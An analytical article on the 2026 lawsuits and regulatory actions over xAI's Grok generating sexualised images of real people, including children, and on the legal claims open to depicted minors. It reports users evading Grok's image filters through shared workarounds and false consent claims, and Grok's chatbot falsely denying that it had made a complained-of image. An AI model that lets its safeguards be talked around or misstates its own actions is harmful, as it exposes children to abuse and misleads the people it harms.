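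xAI narrowed the gap in January 2026. According to Agarwal (2026), in *Musk's xAI limits Grok's ability to create images on X after backlash*, it announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. On paper this is close to the middle course, at least on X. The allegations about the Bentonville photographer concern the period from 30 March onwards, after that announcement.

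Several of xAI's competitors, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow Thorn's principles, according to Creţu and colleagues. Stability AI sets out its own version in *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, Runway describes measures at every stage from training data to users' generations and says they closely follow the same principles. None of these sources mentions xAI as a signatory, though they don't give complete lists.

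Outsiders can rarely check these promises because, as Kale and colleagues note, developers typically release only high-level descriptions of their safeguards. The California plaintiffs allege that every major company except xAI designed its image tools without the ability to make explicit content. This may be broadly true of the companies' policies, but only their internal records could show whether Grok lets through more abusive images per million requests than its competitors.

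### Testing when the test itself may be a crime

Software companies normally look for weaknesses by attacking their own products, a practice called red-teaming. With CSAM, a successful attack would create an illegal image. Kale and colleagues write that, of the groups they consider, only law enforcement may generate CSAM under US law. Hotlines such as NCMEC may hold it and train detection software on it, but may not test whether a generator produces it. AI companies generally can't do any of these things, apart from narrow exceptions for material found on their own platforms.

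Legal uncertainty discourages even specialists from testing. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), an engineer at Thorn said the charity would do more of its own testing if it were clearer which parts were legally risky. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has proposed that Congress protect good-faith testers from prosecution, or that the Justice Department issue a public letter saying it won't prosecute them. According to Mai and colleagues, the United States still had no federal exemption by November 2026.

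Arkansas's *House Bill 1877*, which became law in April 2025, exempts online services from the state's CSAM offences when they generate such images during good-faith "adversarial testing" to prevent abuse. The testing must take place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer. But a state can't waive federal law, so a company that relied on this exemption could still face federal prosecution.

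Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce CSAM, although Mai and colleagues report that the scheme is not yet operating. The Act also bans making or supplying an image generator designed for child abuse, an offence punishable by up to five years in prison.

Meanwhile, researchers test harmless combinations, as with the glasses, or check separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict adult nudity. They then infer from the results whether it could generate abuse material. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to assess, without producing any images, whether somebody has specialised a model for abuse. That should help websites that host other people's models, but it is less relevant to a general-purpose service like Grok, where the main concern is how well the filters work.

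xAI could reasonably argue that federal law kept it from measuring exactly how often Grok would produce CSAM. The law is a much weaker excuse for not testing the surrounding safeguards. Staff could upload photographs of consenting adults, ask for sexual edits and count how often Grok complied, without going near an illegal image. They could also test an age classifier on ordinary family photographs. If Grok routinely sexualised real adults in such tests, xAI would have had good reason to expect the same with a photograph of a 16-year-old.

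## What was known about Grok's sexual images before spring 2026?

xAI did not need a laboratory test to find out whether Grok would sexualise photographs of real people. Around New Year 2026, users of X got it to do so in public, probably millions of times. By the end of January, authorities in North America, Europe and Asia had opened inquiries, written to the company or blocked the tool. xAI dates the Bentonville photographer's first uploads to 30 March, two months later. The Arkansas families can therefore point to a long public record of warnings. But most of it concerns adults, and much of it concerns Grok's public account on X, whereas the photographer allegedly used his own Grok accounts.

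### Spicy mode and how xAI sold it

xAI marketed Grok as permissive before it could make pictures at all. At the launch in November 2023, the company promised that the chatbot would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Sexual images arrived on 4 August 2025 with Grok Imagine, an image and video generator that had a "spicy" setting. An employee had already posted in July that the mode "can do nudity".

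The law firm Berger Montague gave more detail about that summer in a separate class action, which it filed in San José on 23 January 2026 for a woman whose picture Grok had altered. Eleven days before the launch, a senior employee wrote on X that xAI "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team. When a surprised user asked whether xAI did safety, the employee replied, "working on it". Soon after the launch, a reporter who had not asked for nudity received topless videos of a famous singer.

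Virginia, one of the two states that sued in November, alleges that the safety team had only two or three people before the launch, and that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen Grok's restrictions because xAI was behind its rivals (Fox 5 DC, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, 2026). These claims may be right, but they don't independently confirm the earlier press coverage, because both states' lawsuits draw heavily on it (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). xAI's staffing records and internal messages would be much better evidence.

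In a post on 11 August 2025, Musk defended Grok's spicy mode by comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax, two rival videotape formats. Lieff Cabraser, the law firm behind the March class action, interprets this as a reference to the wider choice of pornography on VHS, which won. If so, Musk was describing sexual content as a way to beat competitors.

The plaintiffs also rely on standing instructions for Grok 4 that xAI published on 6 November 2025. These told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and not to take the words "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning that someone was underage. The instructions look bad in light of the 2026 allegations, but xAI wrote them for a general-purpose chatbot, and it isn't clear that the image generator ever received them. A chatbot should not flag a parent's question about a teenage daughter's homework, but an image generator should probably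 treat "girl" in a sexual request as a reference to a minor.

xAI's own reports to NCMEC may be the most awkward part of the 2025 record for the company. According to Virginia, nearly all of the roughly 135,000 reports from 2025 came in the last four months of the year, after spicy mode arrived, at a rate of over 1,000 a day. A company reporting suspected child exploitation at that rate can't easily argue that it never expected users to try it. However, the total doesn't show how many reports were about images Grok had made, and xAI may simply have started reporting more of what it found.

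### The surge around New Year

Berger Montague says Grok's image editing opened to all X users on 24 December 2025. The Independent says a feature for altering real photographs appeared on 29 December, which may have been a second change. By the end of December, anyone on X could get Grok to publish an altered version of a stranger's photograph.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days through 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Many users were asking it to undress women and, in some cases, children.

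People at xAI knew about the problem almost immediately. On 1 January, a member of its technical staff replied to a user who had complained that Grok was altering photographs of children. The next day, Musk responded to posts about the trend with "Poor Grok" and a laughing emoji. Lieff Cabraser cites both responses. Musk's post shows that he had noticed the trend, but not that he had seen any picture of a child.

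Lieff Cabraser also quotes posts in which Grok's own account seemed to admit altering a photograph of girls aged about 12 to 16 on 28 December. These posts are weaker evidence than they look. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) warns that such statements from a chatbot are typically unreliable. It reports that when Berger Montague's client complained to Grok about her altered picture, the chatbot denied making it and claimed it could not generate images. Neither that denial nor an apology from Grok counts as a statement by xAI. The picture from 28 December, if X still has it, would be much stronger evidence.

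### How many images were there?

Several groups tried to measure the surge as it happened or shortly afterwards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced the figures that the lawsuits quote most often, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's counts. AI Forensics, a research group, had published an earlier analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, on 5 January 2026.

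| Source of the count | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images by Grok's X account | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images that Grok posted on X from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | A random 20,000 of about 4.6 million images on X, from 29 December to 8 January | 12,995 were sexualised (65%), including 101 of likely children (0.5%) |
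| An unnamed researcher, cited by Lieff Cabraser | 800 archived links to Grok Imagine pictures and videos | Just under 10% appeared to include CSAM |

From a random sample of 20,000 images, CCDH estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. The sampling error in the larger figure is small because about 65% of the sample was sexualised, but the figure for children is based on only 101 images. By the usual calculation, sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging people's ages could put the true number outside that range.

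CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing, including swimwear, or with fluid meant to look sexual. According to Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not looked at the original photographs or the users' requests, or determined whether anyone had consented. Some of the images may therefore show people who were already wearing swimwear in the original photograph, or people who do not exist.

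The figure of 23,000 images is an estimate that could be too high or too low, and a picture of a child in a swimsuit can be abusive without meeting the American legal definition of CSAM. Vergnolle (2026) therefore overstates the evidence in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* by writing that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. Lieff Cabraser's complaint misstates the sample size as 200,000 images.

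The 2% in the AI Forensics analysis isn't comparable to CCDH's 0.5%, because AI Forensics counted everyone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whether or not the picture was sexual, and used a Google model to guess the ages.

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their total of 1.8 million is lower than CCDH's partly because it leaves out men and children, and they did not estimate a separate number for children. Two teams using different methods both estimated millions of images, so the overall scale is not in serious doubt.

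CCDH's follow-up may matter more to the claims against X Corp. Nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in its sample (only about 30 images) were still publicly accessible on X a week or more later, so the company could have found them.

### Evidence from outside X

None of the large counts covers what people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, which is probably the biggest gap in the record for the Arkansas suits.

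The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal authority to look for CSAM, said on 7 January that its analysts had found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, where users claimed to have made it with Grok Imagine. The head of its hotline said only that the imagery "appears to have been created" with the tool, according to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). The link to Grok seems to rest largely on the claims of the forum's users, who may have been boasting but had little obvious reason to name the wrong program.

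The IWF did not say how many images it found, and its discovery was not based on a representative sample. It also applied British law, which placed the images in the lowest of three severity categories, so they would not necessarily meet the US federal definition. Still, *Illegal child abuse material generated by X's artificial intelligence Grok* (Carroll, 2026) reports that the IWF had received complaints about Grok for days and, until then, had found that the content did not cross the legal threshold.

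The 800 archived links also concern Grok Imagine, and a rate of nearly 10% is alarming. xAI's generator was probably producing such images by early January. But links end up in an archive because somebody saved or shared them, and people may well be more likely to share extreme material, so the rate doesn't establish what share of all private use these images made up.

### What did the January restrictions change?

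On 8 January xAI limited image generation by Grok's X account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images. Researchers cited by Berger Montague estimated on 9 January that Grok was still making 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour. CCDH's total averages about 11,000 an hour during the surge, so the restriction may have cut the rate by more than four-fifths, if the two groups counted roughly the same thing.

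Virginia is harsher, saying the paywall "simply made that generation profitable". It alleges that X's revenue from purchases in its mobile app rose by 18% in a single day. The free app and website remained open, which makes it less convincing that the paywall was meant to make users easier to identify through their card payments.

Then, in mid-January, xAI banned the use of Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing and said it would block such edits in places where they were illegal. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still produce images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters reporters also got Grok to produce sexualised images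 of people after telling it that the subjects had not consented.

Press tests like these show that a system can fail, but not how often. The reporters chose requests they thought might work, and they did not try to make CSAM. The tests are evidence against any claim that xAI had fixed the problem in January. Virginia says its investigators got similar results shortly before it sued in November, but those results can't show what xAI knew in March.

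### The regulators

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease and desist letter two days later. He demanded that the company stop creating, or helping others create, any image of a person under 18 engaged in real or simulated sexual conduct, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). xAI had five days to confirm what it was doing to address the problem. In February Bonta told Reuters that stopping would not excuse what the company had already done, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. No outcome of the investigation had been reported by early December.

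On 23 January, 35 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to xAI, asking it to remove the images it had already produced, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their pictures. The signatories listed in the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI* (2026) include Virginia and Oregon but not Arkansas. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, seeks civil penalties and an injunction against X Corp., the xAI companies and SpaceX.

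Some foreign governments acted faster. In January, Indonesia became the first country to suspend access to Grok, and Malaysia also announced a temporary ban. India's technology ministry demanded that X report on the steps it was taking.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X the same month. By 14 October it had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken its duties to assess risks, take reports from users and moderate illegal content. If Ofcom thinks X did, it must send X a provisional view and allow a reply before making a final decision. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January, and its investigation was still open in early December, when a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

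By October, Ofcom's inquiry had led xAI to stop British users of the standalone Grok service from generating pornographic content, which suggests that the company could have done the same in Arkansas. American evidence rules generally don't let plaintiffs use a safety measure adopted after an injury to prove that a product was defective, but plaintiffs may use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The Arkansas families could more easily use the January restrictions as evidence, because those came before the alleged events in Bentonville.

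### Two accounts of the same product

xAI's position is that criminals misused a product whose rules forbid what they did. X responded to the November lawsuits by saying that the users had violated its terms, and that it continually tests and adjusts its safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Oregon and Virginia Sue Elon Musk's SpaceX Under Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). The company also says that it acts against offenders' accounts and notifies the police. In January X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

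Musk also wrote that month that he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok, "literally zero", and that xAI fixed the bug immediately when "adversarial hacking" produced something unexpected. The first statement is hard to reconcile with the IWF's finding, unless Musk had not heard of it or did not believe that Grok had made the images. The second helps xAI more because it fits what the company alleges about Bentonville. If a user has to try repeatedly to get past filters, Grok has some protection, which weakens the claim that xAI released it with none.

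The plaintiffs answer that xAI promoted content its main rivals refused to make, left its filters easy to evade and profited from the result. In its lawsuit, Virginia calls weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". The state alleges that users openly shared ways around the remaining limits and that xAI was slow to close these loopholes.

Berger Montague argues that with standard filtering and testing, the deepfakes "would never have been created", but no filter blocks everything. The plaintiffs would do better to argue that ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the images, which the drop after 8 January supports.

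The plaintiffs describe xAI's marketing of Grok in somewhat conflicting ways. The Arkansas families' lawyer says xAI sold Grok as rebellious, while Baltimore accuses it of promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people, as GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law* reports. A consumer protection case requires a misleading promise, and a claim about a dangerous product is stronger if the maker advertised the danger. xAI may well have marketed Grok both ways, offering "spicy mode" to subscribers and promising "zero tolerance" to regulators, but its lawyers will surely quote one set of plaintiffs against the other.

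### What could xAI foresee by 30 March?

In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company would have anticipated that general kind of harm, even if it could not have predicted the particular offender or victim. The record against xAI is strong on that standard. By the end of January, the attorney general of its home state had told the company in writing that users were reportedly turning ordinary photographs of children into sexual images. On 16 March, Lieff Cabraser's clients alleged that someone they knew had done this with their school photographs, using an app built on Grok. Police say something very similar happened in Bentonville, where xAI dates the first uploads to 30 March, two weeks after that allegation.

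xAI's best reply is probably that it did foresee the danger and took reasonable steps, including new restrictions and thousands of reports to NCMEC. A jury would then have to decide whether those steps were enough, particularly in Grok's app and on its website.

xAI could not have learned from the January warnings that a picture on its servers in April showed a particular child from Arkansas, even if those warnings made such images foreseeable. This matters because some of the claims open to the families require proof that a defendant acted knowingly, while others require only proof that it was careless. On its own account, xAI knew of specific material in the Bentonville case by 23 April.

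The 16-year-old plaintiff's lawyers have not said publicly when his photographs were altered. He can use the whole record if it happened in April 2026, but if it happened in the autumn of 2025, he would have to rely mainly on how xAI designed and promoted spicy mode, because the New Year surge and the regulators' letters came later.

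## What claims can a depicted child bring against the maker of the tool?

Potts Law Firm names no legal claim in its announcement of the fourth suit, referring only to the "conduct and failures" that the complaint describes. The closest guide to what such a suit can plead is Lieff Cabraser's March complaint in the California class action (No. 5:26-cv-02246). Lieff Cabraser amended it in July to add two plaintiffs and a second AI company, Stability AI, but the firm describes the same mix of federal exploitation, trafficking and state-law claims in both versions.

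The table lists the thirteen counts of the March complaint, not the Arkansas boy's claims. His lawyers may have chosen different ones, partly because Arkansas law is less favorable to plaintiffs than California's on several of these counts.

| Count | Claim in the California complaint | Position of a child suing in Arkansas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producing an altered image of an identifiable minor in order to distribute it | Same federal law |
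| 2 | Distributing CSAM | Same federal law |
| 3 | Possessing CSAM | Same federal law |
| 4 | Benefiting from sex trafficking | Same federal law |
| 5 | California right of publicity | Arkansas has its own publicity statute |
| 6 | California unfair competition | Arkansas's nearest equivalent requires a financial loss |
| 7 | Strict liability for a design defect | Available if Grok is a "product" |
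| 8 | Negligent design | Available, but emotional harm alone may not be enough |
| 9 | Negligent undertaking | Same difficulty as count 8 |
| 10 | Negligence per se (breach of a safety statute) | A breach is only evidence of negligence |
| 11 | Negligent infliction of emotional distress | Arkansas does not recognise this claim |
| 12 | Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Available under the name "outrage" |
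| 13 | Public nuisance | Available if the child's injury differs in kind from the public's |

Section 230 or the First Amendment could still defeat some of these claims even if a family proves every element.

### The federal claim, step by step

Section 2255 of the federal criminal code lets a person who "while a minor, was a victim" of a listed offence sue for the resulting injury. Lawyers often call it Masha's Law, after the survivor whose case prompted Congress to raise the damages in 2006. The plaintiff can sue without a criminal conviction and must prove the offence only to the civil standard of more likely than not.

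The child must first show that the image is CSAM. Section 2256(8)(C) includes morphed images, but only if the child appears to be engaging in "sexually explicit conduct", which means real or simulated sexual acts or the "lascivious exhibition" of certain parts of the body. Nudity alone isn't enough, and an image of a child in swimwear usually won't qualify. The boy's lawyers may therefore have to argue that each image meets the definition, and some deeply humiliating images could fall outside it.

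His age, at least, is not an obstacle, since he is still a minor. The Wyoming plaintiff in California, Jane Doe 4, may have more difficulty meeting the "while a minor" requirement if her stepfather made the images after she became an adult. A companion provision, section 2252A(f), lets "any person aggrieved" sue over the same offences and does not include those words.

For the offence itself, Counts 1 to 3 rely on parts of section 2252A, which describe fairly well what Grok's servers physically do. The code defines "producing" to include manufacturing. The servers generate a new file, hold it at least briefly and send it to the user. Sending it is the purpose of the service, so intent to distribute should not be hard to show either. Lieff Cabraser stresses that the uploaded photographs were lawful until xAI's system altered them.

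xAI will reply that the user produced the image and Grok was the instrument. Musk made the argument in a post of 14 January, which Datta (2026), in *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s xAI*, reproduces: Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" and acts only on users' requests. Judges have often accepted something similar in copyright cases, where they ask whose deliberate act made the copy and tend to pick the customer who pressed the button over the company that owns the automated machine. But those machines mostly reproduced a file that already existed. Grok composes much of the picture itself, and Lieff Cabraser makes a point of alleging that the user controls none of the steps after the instruction.

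The plaintiffs have reason to call xAI the producer of the material, rather than someone who helped another person produce it, because a claim that xAI merely assisted might fail at the outset. The offences listed in Section 2255 do not include the general federal crime of aiding and abetting.

### Can a company "knowingly" produce an image that its software makes on request?

All three offences require that the defendant acted knowingly, which is the hardest part of the federal claim to prove. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held under a related statute that the defendant must know both that the material is sexual and that it shows a minor. A company's knowledge comes from its employees, and nobody at xAI looks at most of the images Grok makes.

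A plaintiff could most easily prove that xAI knew about the problem in general. It had sent NCMEC a very large number of reports, and California's attorney general had written to it about altered photographs of children. That is probably not enough, because the offence is knowingly producing CSAM, not knowingly running a service that some customers will use to produce it. If general awareness were sufficient, every large photo-hosting company would be committing a serious crime, since they all know that some of their users upload CSAM.

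Wilful blindness is a more promising route. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Having a weak filter doesn't meet that standard, but deciding not to install one because of what it would find might. Virginia alleges that Musk pressed staff to loosen Grok's restrictions, and the families' lawyers will probably look for evidence there. But loosening a restriction is not the same as avoiding knowledge, and the lawyers would need the internal messages to prove the latter.

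Suppose xAI's own classifier scored a picture as likely CSAM and the system delivered it anyway. The families would argue that xAI knew what the picture was, because software it built to detect such images had detected this one. xAI would answer that a score is only an estimate of probability, often an inaccurate one, and that no person ever saw it. Courts have not settled whether such a score counts as knowledge. If it did, a company that checked its images would face more liability than one that didn't, so judges might be reluctant to rule that way.

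The families' case is strongest for the last week of the alleged use, after xAI's report of 23 April. If an employee had reviewed the photographer's account by then, every later image went to a customer xAI knew was making CSAM, and a jury could reasonably find that xAI acted knowingly. If software filed the report automatically, the argument is much weaker. According to Lieff Cabraser, the California plaintiffs allege that xAI's report about Jane Doe 4's stepfather attached the original photograph and none of the generated images. If so, a report from xAI doesn't prove that anyone there had opened the images.

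The possession count has a different problem. xAI presumably held the Bentonville images after reporting them, but the law requires companies to preserve what they report and shields them from most claims for doing so. The families would have a stronger claim if they could show that xAI kept such images for its own purposes. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action alleging that xAI does so by reusing abusive outputs to train Grok. The plaintiff would still have to show that the company knew what was in the training data.

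X Corp. has an additional defence. The photographer allegedly used Grok accounts, and if he never made or posted the images through X, it is hard to see what X Corp. produced, distributed or possessed. The families might have to rely on any part X Corp. played in promoting Grok, which is an argument for the state-law claims.

### What *Doe v. Boland* decided

In the closest precedent on altered photographs, the families of two girls sued Dean Boland under sections 2252A(f) and 2255. Boland, a lawyer, worked as an expert witness for people accused of child pornography offences. To show courts how hard it was to tell real images from fakes, he had altered innocent stock photographs of the girls to appear sexually explicit and displayed the results in court.

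In 2012 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three nearby states, rejected Boland's argument that the girls had suffered no personal injury. It reasoned that such an image injures a child's reputation and emotional wellbeing, much as a defamatory statement would, and that a child who has not seen the picture must still live with its existence. It upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl without requiring either to prove how much money her injury was worth.

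The decision helps the Arkansas families a great deal on that point. They can use it to answer the objection that no one touched the child, and a boy whose images never left the photographer's devices could rely on it too. Arkansas is in the Eighth Circuit, so the decision doesn't bind a judge there, but it is the obvious place to start.

The Boland case gives the families almost no help in proving that xAI knew about the images. Boland chose the photographs, altered them himself and knew exactly what he had made. His counterpart in Bentonville is the person who uploaded the portraits, and xAI will say that it is closer to the maker of Boland's editing software. The families can answer that ordinary editing software did not run on its maker's servers or draw the picture for him. That makes xAI more involved than the software's maker was, but the families would still have to prove what xAI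 knew.

### What the damages come to

A plaintiff who wins under Section 2255 can choose either actual damages, which compensate for the harm proved, or liquidated damages of $150,000, which are available without proof of the amount of harm. The court also awards legal costs and may add punitive damages.

The statute doesn't specify whether the $150,000 is for each victim or each violation. Lieff Cabraser's complaint paraphrases the law as providing "$150,000 per victim" but two paragraphs later requests $150,000 "per violation". Counts 2 and 3 request that sum from each defendant. The table applies several readings to one child and to the four children in the Arkansas suits, assuming ten images per child for the calculation.

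| Reading of the $150,000 | One child | Four children |
|---|---|---|
| Once per victim | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Once for each of the three offences | $450,000 | $1.8 million |
| Once for each offence, from each of the three Arkansas defendants | $1.35 million | $5.4 million |
| Once per image, with ten images per child | $1.5 million | $6 million |

The reading in the first row is the most likely. In *Prewett v. Weems* (2014), the Sixth Circuit held that the sum applies once per victim, regardless of the number of violations. At the time, the statute made $150,000 a minimum. Since 2018, it has been an alternative to actual damages. If anything, the new wording supports the same reading, because one fixed sum now replaces all the damages a victim could otherwise prove. The per-image reading also produces absurd totals. Jane Doe 4 alleges about 7,000 images, which would come to $1.05 billion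 for one plaintiff.

Liquidated damages in Arkansas would be trivial next to xAI's legal fees, so a large verdict would have to come from actual or punitive damages. Liquidated damages matter much more in the California class action, where the plaintiffs say the class contains at least thousands of children. At $150,000 each, 2,000 members would be owed $300 million. Liquidated damages also matter to a family that would rather not have a child's distress examined in court to set the amount.

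### The trafficking claim

Count 4 appeals to plaintiffs because it sets a lower standard of knowledge, although a trafficking claim seems out of place in a case about altered photographs. Section 1595 allows a trafficking victim to sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that the defendant "knew or should have known" was engaged in trafficking. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so the January warnings would matter far more under this standard.

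The difficulty is showing that trafficking occurred. For a child victim, the underlying crime involves recruiting, obtaining or soliciting a minor who will be caused to take part in a commercial sex act, meaning a sex act for which someone gives or receives something of value. The California plaintiffs say that producing and trading CSAM of them was the commercial sex act. They allege that the perpetrator exchanged their images for other material, which may satisfy the requirement that something of value changed hands. But a child in a morphed image took part in no sex act, and xAI will argue that the claim therefore fails.

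Taking part in a venture is also hard to show. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit allowed a trafficking claim to proceed against the software company Salesforce, which had allegedly given years of tailored business help to Backpage, a website notorious for sex advertisements. A man who opens four Grok accounts doesn't get that kind of tailored help. The trafficking claim is probably the weakest federal claim for the Arkansas families, whose lawyers have not publicly alleged any trade in the images.

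### Is Grok a product?

A design defect claim best matches the public argument of the families' lawyer that xAI should have built a safer tool. Under Arkansas law, a business that supplies a product is liable if the product had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous and the defect was a proximate cause of harm. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the business was careless, and need not have bought or used the product. Whether xAI knew about a particular image is irrelevant.

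Other plaintiffs have already applied this theory to Grok. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, claims in a New York suit that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed", the ABA Journal reports. But judges disagree about whether software is a product. In 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers issued an *Order granting and denying in part* motions by several social media companies to dismiss claims by young people. She considered the apps' functions one at a time rather than asking whether a whole app is a product, and some of the design claims survived. In Florida, a federal judge let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI on product liability grounds over her teenager's suicide, Futurism reports.

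However, Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed claims against TikTok and YouTube in February 2025 because the plaintiffs had not clearly identified a defective "product" or a plausible design flaw, according to King & Spalding, a law firm for the defense. She also dismissed their amended complaint, in an *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*. Claiming that "Grok is defective" is therefore too vague, and the Arkansas families would do better to identify a specific function, such as sexual edits of uploaded photographs, and the check it lacks.

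Arkansas's definition of a product is also less helpful to the families than those of many states. Its Product Liability Act defines a product as "any tangible object or goods produced". A model on a company's servers is not tangible, so the families would have to argue that it counts as "goods" or that software deserves the same treatment as the devices it runs on. A federal judge could send that question to the Arkansas Supreme Court instead of predicting how it would rule.

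If Grok does qualify, xAI has a second reply. Arkansas measures danger by what an ordinary user would expect, including what is commonly known about the product's risks. By spring 2026, people who followed the news knew that Grok could digitally undress people in photographs, and "spicy mode" was well known. The marketing evidence that makes xAI look irresponsible could therefore help it here. The families answer that the person who needed a warning was the child in the photograph, who never used the product. That is a fair point, but the test refers to users and buyers.

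OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said chatbots should not be treated as defective products and that the real issue is free speech. He was speaking about the suits against OpenAI over the shooting.

### Negligence, and whether the user's crime breaks the chain

A negligence claim avoids the question of whether software is a product. A family has to show that xAI owed the child a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused damage. Duty is contestable because the law doesn't generally require anyone to protect strangers from criminals. The families will say that they are asking xAI only to take care with images that its own system makes.

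Causation has two parts. The first is whether the harm would have happened without xAI's carelessness. xAI can argue that other image generators were available, including many that people can download and run without safeguards. But Michigan Public reported that, according to Jane Doe 4's lawyer, police told her that her stepfather used Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other models. Similar evidence from Bentonville would be useful, but none is public.

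The second part is whether a user's crime breaks the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the injury. In Arkansas, as in most states, a later act by somebody else doesn't excuse the first wrongdoer if that act was reasonably foreseeable. By 30 March, xAI had good reason to foresee that a user might sexualise a child's photograph. Its best reply is that this user's conduct was more unusual because he allegedly worked around the filters. But people had been looking for ways around Grok's filters for months, and a company that installs filters presumably expects someone to test them.

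Goldman also objects that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear. This objection is serious when a chatbot has talked to someone who later commits violence, because many other things may have influenced that person. It is much weaker here because the image itself is the injury, and if the records show that Grok made it, no one has to explain the user's psychology to show what caused it. How a jury would divide the blame between the company and the user is a separate question.

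The greater obstacle in Arkansas may be the lack of a physical injury. Its courts generally don't award damages for mental anguish caused by negligence unless the plaintiff was also physically injured, and they don't recognise a separate claim for negligent infliction of emotional distress. The harms that Potts Law Firm listed when it announced its first two suits did not include a physical injury. xAI could therefore ask the judge to dismiss the negligence claim even assuming it was careless. The product claim is open to the same objection, because a supplier is liable for "harm to a person or to property" and it isn't obvious that distress alone qualifies.

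Count 9, one of two variations on negligence that look even weaker, claims that xAI took on the task of preventing CSAM and did it badly. The plaintiffs against TikTok and YouTube lost on a similar argument, that the platforms had taken on a duty to handle reports of dangerous videos properly by offering tools for reporting them. A child who has never used Grok would also struggle to show reliance on xAI's precautions, although showing that the company's conduct increased the risk may be enough.

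Count 10 alleges that xAI broke the federal duty to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit let two young men pursue a claim of this type against X Corp., over how long Twitter took to report a video of them. The present evidence gives little support for the claim in the Bentonville case, because xAI did report the photographer. A family would therefore have to show that the company knew about him well before it reported him.

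### Emotional distress and privacy

The Arkansas claim of outrage does not require physical injury. The plaintiff must show that the defendant intended to cause emotional distress, or knew or should have known that it was likely, and that the defendant's extreme and outrageous conduct caused more distress than a reasonable person could be expected to endure. The standard for the defendant's state of mind is low because "should have known" is enough, and few judges would doubt that the child's distress was severe.

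Outrageousness is the hard element to prove, as Arkansas courts interpret it narrowly. Altering a child's school portrait in this way plainly qualifies, but the user did that. The families would have to persuade a court that selling a tool with sexual modes and inadequate filters, and continuing to sell it after January, went beyond all bounds of decency. xAI will point to its rules, restrictions and reports as evidence that it was trying to prevent abuse. The marketing evidence and Musk's jokes about the trend would probably hurt xAI more on this claim than on the other state-law claims.

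Privacy is less promising than it sounds, because the law divides it into several separate claims:

- Intrusion covers prying into someone's private affairs. An ordinary portrait isn't a secret, and the user supplied it.
- Public disclosure of private facts requires facts, and the altered image is false.
- False light fits a faked image much better, but the defendant must have given it wide publicity. Sending it to one user is unlikely to count.
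- Appropriation means using someone's likeness for one's own benefit. xAI would say that it sold subscriptions, and that no child's face helped to sell them.

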